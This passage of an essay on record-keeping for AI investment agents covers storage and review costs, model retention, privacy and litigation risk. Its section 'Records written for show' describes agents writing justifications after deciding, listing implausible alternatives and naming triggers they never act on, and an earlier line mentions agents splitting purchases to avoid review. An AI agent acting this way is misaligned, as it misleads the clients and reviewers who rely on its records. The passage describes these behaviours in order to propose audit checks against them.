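Reviewing an agent's records costs much more than storing them. An agent that makes 10,000 trades a year and saves two megabytes for each would produce 20 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Reviewing every file for half an hour would take 5,000 hours, more than two people work in a year. A deployer could keep a short automatic record for routine trades and a full file for decisions that commit a large share of the client's money or are hard to reverse. It would also need to watch for agents that split one large purchase into many small ones.

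Keeping the model may be harder than keeping the documents. Developers retire old models, sometimes within a year or two, and a deployer that rents access to a model usually cannot save a copy. The deployer could ask the developer to preserve each version for an agreed period, or choose a downloadable model for work that may need review years later.

The risk to privacy is more serious. A good file records why an investment suits the client, so it may contain details about illness, divorce or family disputes. European data protection law bars organizations from keeping personal data longer than necessary, which conflicts with saving everything in case of a lawsuit. Careful drafting can reduce the conflict. The file in the example needs to include the woman's $40,000 a year and the fact that she may need more for care, but not her diagnosis. The deployer can store her name separately and limit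 access to the rest.

Deployers may worry more about giving evidence to their opponents. The nephew's lawyers would have found both of the agent's mistakes in a detailed file. But a good file can end a weak case sooner. The Department of Labor's proposal cites an estimate by the insurer Chubb that defending an ERISA case up to summary judgment can cost $4 million to $8 million in lawyers' fees. Much of that money pays for discovering and reconstructing what a committee did. A sealed file from the day of the decision would leave less to reconstruct, though it would not remove these costs.

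Whether a deployer is safer keeping records depends on how courts treat missing ones. A deployer is safer keeping none if the client has to prove carelessness without them, but if courts resolve doubts against a deployer that kept no records, as they may for trustees, it is safer to keep them even when they contain mistakes.

### Records written for show

An AI agent can fill in all nine items for any purchase, including one it has already decided to make. It can list alternatives that no sensible investor would choose, then give convincing reasons for rejecting them. Adding items to the form would make the files longer without preventing this.

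Surprise checks are more useful. A reviewer can pick a few files at random, remove the chosen investment from the frozen information, and rerun the decision. In the private credit case, the agent should usually buy the high-yield bond fund or keep the existing bonds, since it recorded these as its serious alternatives. If it repeatedly buys something not listed in the file, the recorded comparison probably did not reflect how it made the decision.

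The reviewer can also check whether the agent reviews an investment when one of its triggers occurs. An agent that names three events in every file but never follows up on them is listing them only to fill out the file. A deployer can automate this check by matching each trigger with the agent's later tool calls. The check would have exposed the missed report on overdue loans while the trust could still get most of its money back.
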